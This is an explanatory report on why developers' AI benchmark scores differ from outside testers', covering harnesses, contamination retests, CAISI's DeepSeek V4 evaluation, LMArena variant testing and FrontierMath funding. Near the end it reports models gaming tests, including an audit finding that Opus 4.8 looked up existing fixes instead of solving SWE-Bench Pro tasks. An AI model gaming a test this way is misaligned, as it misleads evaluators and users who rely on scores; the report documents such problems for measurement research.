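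The tester writes the prompt, and its wording can change a model's score. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured this effect on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. They ran six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 sensible prompts for each dataset, and compared the results with the models' scores on a public leaderboard. Most models' leaderboard scores were above the median of their scores across the prompts.

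A developer could raise its model's rank by choosing the prompts. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model, bge-large, its best prompts and left the others on their defaults, bge-large rose from fifth to third. When they gave one model its best prompts and the other five their worst, any of the six could come first. Ordinary contributors to the leaderboard can't choose their rivals' prompts, but a company that tests rival models for its own announcement can.

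This pattern can arise without bad faith when a developer tries some prompts while building a model and reports the score from the one that works best. The model may also have been trained on the published prompt's wording, in which case that prompt should outperform those written by outsiders. On several tasks, however, the default prompts understated the BGE models' performance. The study covered only small models and English text. Prompts now matter less for large reasoning models on simple question sets, according to Epoch.

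The harness, or scaffold as Epoch calls it, includes the model's tools and matters more. Epoch reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The programming interface used to reach the model can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

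*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores with two harnesses on a hidden set of the test's interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, an outside group, ran both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harness unusually well. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's private reasoning and summarising long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. The second setup also cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

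OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. It reported that turning on the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI pointed out that its products keep this reasoning.

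Both harnesses are reasonable choices. ARC Prize's standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while OpenAI's features show what its customers get. ARC Prize now reports both results. The large gain with OpenAI's features is good evidence for the developers' claim that they know best how to draw out a model's abilities. The gain also appeared in the outsider's rerun, so it did not depend on OpenAI doing the measuring.

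The budget, or how much text a model may write, also affects its score. A model that can write more can try more approaches and check its work. A low limit can cut it off before it answers, which counts as a wrong answer. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. But more effort did not always help, as Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% at the low setting.

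The number of attempts also affects the score. One common method is to ask the same question several times and submit the most frequent answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over five independent attempts will then be right about 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to about 32%. Voting therefore helps a model that already tends towards the right answer. The pass@k rule, which counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, can give much higher scores. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various older models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run.

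Errors in outsiders' tests can also widen the gap. If a company's servers fail to respond, the tester may have to mark the answer wrong. When Epoch tested a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, it marked 21 of the 290 problems wrong after repeated connection errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A later rerun did not have these errors. Such faults nearly always lower a score, and outsiders are more exposed to them because they often reach a model through another company's service. Developers' scores will therefore probably be somewhat higher than outsiders' even if everyone is honest.

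Finally, a score depends on which result the tester publishes. When OpenAI announced Astra, it described the scores as "the maximum at any effort". In ARC Prize's figures, Astra's scores with OpenAI's features switched on ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort levels and averaged 98.3%, so the maximum was 1.6 points above the average. OpenAI disclosed that it was reporting maximums, but they would not be comparable with a rival's score at one fixed setting.

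OpenAI revised several other figures within hours of that announcement. Forlini found that it changed the score it gave for Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, on the hardest FrontierMath problems from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that its changes were corrections and that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version, harness and run. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI, since it raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test. Still, a score that moves by almost 10 points in a few hours is a poor basis for ranking two models.

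### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's involved several of these choices at once. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, then its flagship model, on FrontierMath, a test Epoch AI had developed with OpenAI's funding. The model scored a little over 25%, while earlier models had scored under 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April (Crouse, 2025) Epoch published its own results, in which the released model scored about 10%.

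OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power while answering. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the December results also included a lower figure, in line with what Epoch later found. A careful reader could have seen both figures in the chart, but news coverage featured the higher one.

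Epoch also tested a different version of the model, the o3 that OpenAI released, which used less computing power than the version that scored 25%. The ARC Prize Foundation found a similar drop on its own puzzles, where the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

The problem sets also differed. Epoch says that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290. If the larger set contained the smaller one, this difference cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 is 29. Even if all 29 had come from the original 180, the released model would have scored 16% on them.

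Epoch could only guess at the rest, suggesting that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power. Scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, also differed. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, while Epoch's own run gave 11%. Epoch's set-up also lets models run Python, so access to the tool is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. In a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch said that it lacked "full insight into their methods".

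Epoch's figures also had weaknesses. In November 2025 Epoch raised its limit on the text a model could use per problem tenfold, to a million tokens, because newer models kept reaching the old limit, which may have held some scores down. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A wrong answer key would have affected OpenAI's scores as well as Epoch's.

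It is fair to criticize OpenAI for advertising the 25% score, which came from a system the public could not use, under conditions nobody outside the company could reproduce. Publishing the budget, harness and list of test problems alongside the score would have shown readers these limits in December. Nothing in this record shows that OpenAI invented the score.

### What matching scores can hide

A match between a developer's score and an outsider's score on the same test is good evidence that the developer ran the test competently and reported the result accurately, but much weaker evidence about the model's ability.

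Developers' and outsiders' scores can be compared only on tests for which the developer published a score. If a developer publishes only its best results, outsiders may match every one of them even though the published scores make the system look better overall than it is.

The other reason is that training aimed at the test raises both scores by a similar amount, so the gap stays close to zero. SPAR lists this among the limits of Donahue's study, and it applies equally to Epoch's eight models.

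## Retests with questions developers have not seen

A tester can check whether a developer prepared its system for a known test by giving the system both that test and an unseen one matched in subject, style and difficulty. The tester treats any drop in score on the unseen test as the effect of preparation, which here includes contamination, practice on similar questions, and choosing the version of a system that happens to suit the test.

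The fall has four possible parts:

fall = preparation + extra difficulty of the new test + differences in running and marking + chance

Suppose a system scores 85% on the known test and 75% on the new one. If systems that could not have prepared for either test score 4 points lower on the new one, preparation explains only about 6 points of the first system's 10-point drop. Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet, so testers may also give both tests to people to compare their difficulty.

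Equal running conditions matter most when testing AI agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

### An unseen twin of a school arithmetic test

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems that became a standard test of language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI built GSM1k, a counterpart of 1,205 problems that developers had not seen, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

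Human writers, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer was different. After a further quality audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The team then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

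Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, which is within chance of the 20% they would get by guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems seemed no harder, though fourteen people can give only a rough answer.
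- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. This check is weak, because models that old solve few problems of either kind.

Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic; Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

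Memorisation of test items explains part of this. A model that has trained on a text usually assigns it a high probability, and models that assigned high probabilities to GSM8K's problems tended to have larger falls in score. But the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest falls assigned the problems a fairly low probability, and the scores of the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, fell very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained their models on similar problems, or had chosen the final version by its GSM8K score.

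The leading models' scores may have held up because their developers kept test items out of the training data, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and they doubt that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a retest can miss contamination in a strong system, because having seen some of the questions adds almost nothing to its score when it can already solve nearly every question on both tests.

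### Practice on a type of question

GSM1k has the same format as GSM8K, so practice on that format raises scores on both tests and does not cause a drop between them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found a way to measure this kind of preparation, which they call training on the test task. Developers do this when they use knowledge of a test in training without including its items. For example, they may add question-and-answer material to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test items.

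They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had extra training to follow instructions. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = *α*·max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *β*·*N* + *r*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *β* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

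Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant. The team also gave copies of the older models a similar advantage by training them on this material, then removed it by giving all the models the same training.

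Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other tests, HellaSwag and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (which is unrelated to Chollet's ARC), the newer models at first did no better than older ones. They did better when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, so they had apparently improved at answering multiple-choice questions.

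Whether this counts as inflation depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who uses a model as released benefits from its practice, so the newer models are better for that user. But the 19-point advantage is poor evidence that newer training methods produce more able models from the same computing power. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend making equal preparation a standard part of testing, because different benchmarks then rank models more consistently (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Outsiders can do this only with models they can train further, usually those with downloadable weights.

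### Retests of newer models

Since 2024, researchers have run these retests in several ways. *Test of Time* (2025) describes studies that rewrite known questions and others that compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data. In the studies that rewrote questions, models consistently scored lower on the new versions.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination can raise scores by deliberately contaminating a model. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, was trained on 15,000 clean examples. Another was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of every item in six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. Both copies took the same tests, so difficulty cannot explain the 10.8-point gap. A third copy, trained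 on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Contamination therefore produced about half the gain that came from training on many more clean examples.

The largest recent drops in score come from tests of AI agents that write software. Lo and Lo (2026) altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a public set of programming tasks, to create MaxxBench. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks with two current Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

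These falls are probably too large to be chance, although each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. The GSM1k team had used human solvers to check that their new questions were as hard as the originals, but the repeat included no such check for the altered tasks. A change in marking can also lower scores by as much. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing the tasks, and the top five agents lost 14.6 points on average because the old checks had accepted some of their faulty code.

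A comparison between two unmatched tests is even weaker evidence. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older programming test, and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that some mid-range models had been overperforming on easier and perhaps contaminated tests. But a small model could also score zero on DeepSWE because the tasks are longer and harder.

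### Direct evidence of exposure

A model's output sometimes contains material that it could hardly have produced without seeing the test, and this evidence does not depend on matching the difficulty of two tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. The tasks come from public software projects that many developers use as training data, so the exposure may well have been accidental.

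*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for models stating rules that appear only in the hidden checks of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a task about writing a Bach-style chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden checks enforced, though nobody had given it any. A model could guess these ranges, since music textbooks contain conventional ones. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) report a finding that is harder to explain as a guess. When they edited tasks to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

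Some base models recite test questions. After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next ones in the test, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions and in one case a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

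The method is better at identifying suspect scores than at correcting them, so the adjusted averages are not good estimates of ability. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%, but a model that has memorised a problem may also be able to solve it, as GSM1k showed. The method also misses items that a model trained on but does not recite.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reports that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so the results did not influence its choice.

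To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method from human testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the version CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

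CAISI set the scale so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus has about three times V4's odds on any given task. If V4 has a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, Opus has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If V4 has a 20% chance, Opus has about a 43% chance. Given CAISI's margins of error on the two scores, the ratio of the odds is between about 2.4 and 3.7.

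The results on the separate tests show where the difference came from.

| Test | Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Opus's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63 | 46 | 17 |
| PortBench (translating software between programming languages) | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46 | 32 | 14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 79 | 74 | 5 |
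| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91 | 90 | 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95 | 96 | −1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72 | 74 | −2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94 | 96 | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 | −5 |

Nearly all of Opus's advantage comes from the first three tests, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. Opus leads by an average of about 16 points on those three, while V4 is slightly ahead on the other six. CAISI also weights the five subject areas equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the three tests with large gaps carry half the weight of the nine that V4 took. If every test counted equally, they would carry a third, and V4 would probably appear closer to the frontier.

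CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA result, so misreporting or a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap between two months and eight. The choice of tests is a better explanation. DeepSeek may have reported results in the subjects where V4 is strongest, or it may have prepared V4 for well-known tests.

The evaluation cannot show whether V4 did worse on PortBench and the ARC puzzles because they were unseen or because they test different skills from GPQA. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's later report describes as public, so a large gap can appear even on a public test. (CAISI had to estimate V4's score on that test from part of it.) Testing V4 on a matched, unseen version of one of DeepSeek's chosen tests would help to distinguish the two explanations.

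A single ability score also fits V4 poorly. The formula gives Opus a higher chance of success than V4 on every task, yet V4 scored higher on four of the nine tests. Those leads are small and may be due to chance. Still, V4 seems to match Opus in science and mathematics and trail it in other areas, which is more useful for a buyer to know than either the two-month or the eight-month figure.

CAISI found a similar pattern two months later. The Chinese company Z.ai had placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, but both scored about 91% on GPQA. CAISI again reproduced the developer's GPQA score. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. Weak elicitation by CAISI is therefore not an obvious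 explanation for the gap.

### How tests stay unseen, and how they leak

The makers of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, keep two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that the private set is for final scoring in competitions and should be free from leaks. The semi-private set has passed through commercial companies' servers, so there is some risk that it has leaked. Models like GPT-5.5 run only on servers that their developer or a cloud company controls, so testers have to send the questions there. ARC Prize therefore requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain the data. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps this promise.

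When a model's weights are downloadable, testers can run it on their own machines without showing its developer the questions. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, but it used cloud services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's. PortBench is therefore better hidden from the Chinese developers than from the American ones. Nothing suggests that an American company trained on it, but the difference could matter more as CAISI keeps using the same tasks.

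| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private set | ARC-AGI-2's private tasks | Cannot test models that run only on outside servers |
| Semi-private set | ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, GSM1k | Outside servers receive the questions |
| Newly written, then published | DeepSWE | Developers can train on it after publication |
| Regularly renewed | SWE-rebench | Answers may already be online |
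| Generated by software | FLAME | Questions may follow patterns that a model can learn |

The GSM1k team also had to send its problems to outside servers, so it kept a few finished problems that it never sent to anyone. If a later model did much better on the problems the team had sent than on those it had kept, a leak would be the likely cause. With so few problems in reserve, the comparison could reveal only a large leak.

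Newly written tests are protected from contamination only for a while. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), DeepSWE's makers wrote 113 new tasks and kept the solutions out of the public software projects concerned, so that the solutions would not end up in training data. About six months after VentureBeat reported DeepSWE's first results, two models scored over 13 points higher on the original tasks than on altered versions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) similarly warns that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated within a few months.

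SWE-rebench, another programming test, continually collects new tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This keeps the tasks out of older models' training data, but an agent may still look up the answers during the test unless the test prevents it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. The audit found that in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Opus 4.8 solved, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the projects' histories and restricted internet access.

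Generated questions are easy to replace. The simplest generators change the numbers in a fixed problem, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers only a small part of a subject. FLAME, the generator in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), writes entirely new problems from source material. Three leading models correctly guessed missing parts of its questions much less often than they did with existing benchmarks, which suggests less contamination. FLAME's makers suspect that patterns in some questions still helped the models guess.

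Writing the questions after a model is released offers the firmest protection, because the developer cannot have trained that model on them. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose monthly rounds in which testers write new questions and use them only on models that are already public. Because the questions change each round, testers need a way to put the scores on a common scale.

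### Checking the people who keep the secret

Outsiders cannot check the questions in a hidden test, whether it belongs to Forum AI or to a government. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, even though experts had already vetted the set. A secret test may have just as many faults, and developers whose models score badly cannot point them out. Wohnig and colleagues also object that private tests give their owners sole control over access, updates and scoring.

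Wohnig and colleagues' remedy is to delay publishing the questions. Before a round, each tester publishes a hash of the questions, a short code computed from the text that would change if the text did. After the tests, a public random draw selects some questions for release, and other testers check them against the code and rerun them. The rest are released at the end of the round. This shows that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the results. Because the questions could still be unfair, Wohnig and colleagues also want other testers to review them, and a board with changing members from several institutions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks for an audit trail with every leaderboard, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

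CAISI raises a different concern because it is an American government body, and its main finding about V4 was how far a Chinese model trailed American ones. A national interest could influence which tests it chooses and how it weights them, without anyone falsifying a score. However, its published results do not all favour American companies. It found that V4 cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

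CAISI's choice of tests has changed over time. When it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it used eight benchmarks, which did not include the three on which V4 later did worst. New tests made sense, because leading models were scoring above 90% on the mathematics tests, which left little room to tell them apart. But CAISI did not say when it had committed to the new set, so outsiders cannot confirm that it did so before seeing any results. It could avoid this doubt in future by publishing the list of tests, the weight given to each and a hash of the secret questions before the next model comes out. Since V4's model weights are public, a laboratory in a third country could already repeat the public tests, but it would need CAISI's permission to run PortBench.

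## Documented cases of developers' influence over tests

Score gaps and retests can show that something raised a developer's score, but they rarely show who did what. In a documented case, readers can use contracts, logs and the parties' own statements to trace a published score to someone's decision, and one good case is enough to prove that a particular way of influencing scores exists.

Even a long list of cases would not show how often developers influence tests, because people mostly investigate tests that seem to have gone wrong. Suppose developers improperly influence one test in ten, and the public learns the details of half of those tests but only 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 tests, the public would hear about 50 unsound ones and 45 sound ones, and might conclude that about half of all tests are unsound. Outsiders' complaints drew attention to the problems at LMArena, FrontierMath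 and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, but METR and OpenAI each reported a problem with one of its own tests.

### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

Visitors to LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. LMArena runs the test and publishes the ranking. The developer decides which version of its model to enter.

LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. This works like the formula CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, but with a second model in place of the task. A model with score *A* beats a model with score *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

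In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they did not find the model that good. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the public one. The entry had "Experimental" in its name, but LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the tuning clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the public version to the site.

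Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions. They collected about 5,800 head-to-head contests from the site between January and March and worked out which company had made each unnamed model. Meta had tested 27 private variants in March alone, and another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories none. A developer could see each variant's score and withdraw the variant without the score being published, so it could test many versions and keep the one that scored highest, partly by luck.

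To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the company where most of them work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was only noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose the higher of two noisy scores still gains an advantage.

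The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in ability, while LMArena simulated identical ones, as *Feedback on Figure 7* explains, so LMArena's figure measures only the effect of luck.

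LMArena's estimate is plausible as the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points on average. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The margins of error on the two identical Cohere models imply a standard error of about 11 points, which would give the best of 27 such variants an extra 22 points. Either way, the advantage shrinks as new votes come in after release.

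LMArena sees any larger gain as real improvement and thinks it is good that the site helps developers find their best models. This defence works only if the developer releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

Testing private variants gives a developer data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues trained one model on no Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The second won 49.9% of contests on ArenaHard, a related test, compared with 23.5% for the first, but did little better on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about a ranking based on human votes. Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings have a 98.6% correlation, but training could still raise a model's score on one more than on the other.

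Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues disclose that they began investigating it after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few contests. LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use private testing, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

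Under its revised policy of May 2025, LMArena labels a score "provisional" if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removes the label after 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes behind the public ranking. It did not adopt the main recommendations of Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private variant's score and to set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time. A developer could still test ten variants, withdraw nine and get no label. If each variant received 3,000 votes, luck would add about 10 points to the first published score of the highest-scoring variant, enough to gain a place or two where models' scores are close.

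### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems

OpenAI gained influence over FrontierMath by funding it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which mathematicians wrote for Epoch. OpenAI owns the problems and can see the questions and solutions, apart from a reserved set. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the test in detail while its rivals could not.

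Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder, because the contract required OpenAI's permission and Epoch did not yet have it. OpenAI gave permission shortly before presenting o3's record score in December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until people raised concerns.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know who was funding it. Epoch accepts that it should have communicated better, since its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote, in a comment quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that openness with contributors should have been a condition of the deal.

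Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders could not check. The promise covered only training, so OpenAI could still use FrontierMath scores to choose among versions of a model or prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on reserved problems.

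The reserved set was to have 50 problems. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI, but according to Epoch's fuller account, OpenAI would receive the questions and only the solutions would stay hidden. Withholding the solutions prevents a developer from training on them, but the developer could still train on similar problems or pay mathematicians to solve the reserved ones.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small advantage. If a model's true score is 25%, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points between its scores on the 50 reserved problems and the other 250 could plausibly be due to chance.

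Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work, and to publish the same information. On its FrontierMath results page, it now discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest. Readers can now take this arrangement into account, although it is still in place.

### Marking at the Mathematical Olympiad

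The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six new problems worth seven points each. Its organisers set the problems and keep them secret until the exam, so developers cannot prepare a model for those exact problems. In July 2025, several AI companies tried unreleased models on what Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls a computerized approximation of the exam. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

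OpenAI and Google ran the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) test themselves but used different markers. OpenAI found former medallists to mark its answers, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores at International Math*. Google's answers went to IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' work. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score in a statement quoted by SpaceDaily.

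*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that OpenAI also announced its result first, right after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the IMO's board had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. In the same remarks, which Willison reproduces, Hassabis described Google's result as officially graded and certified.

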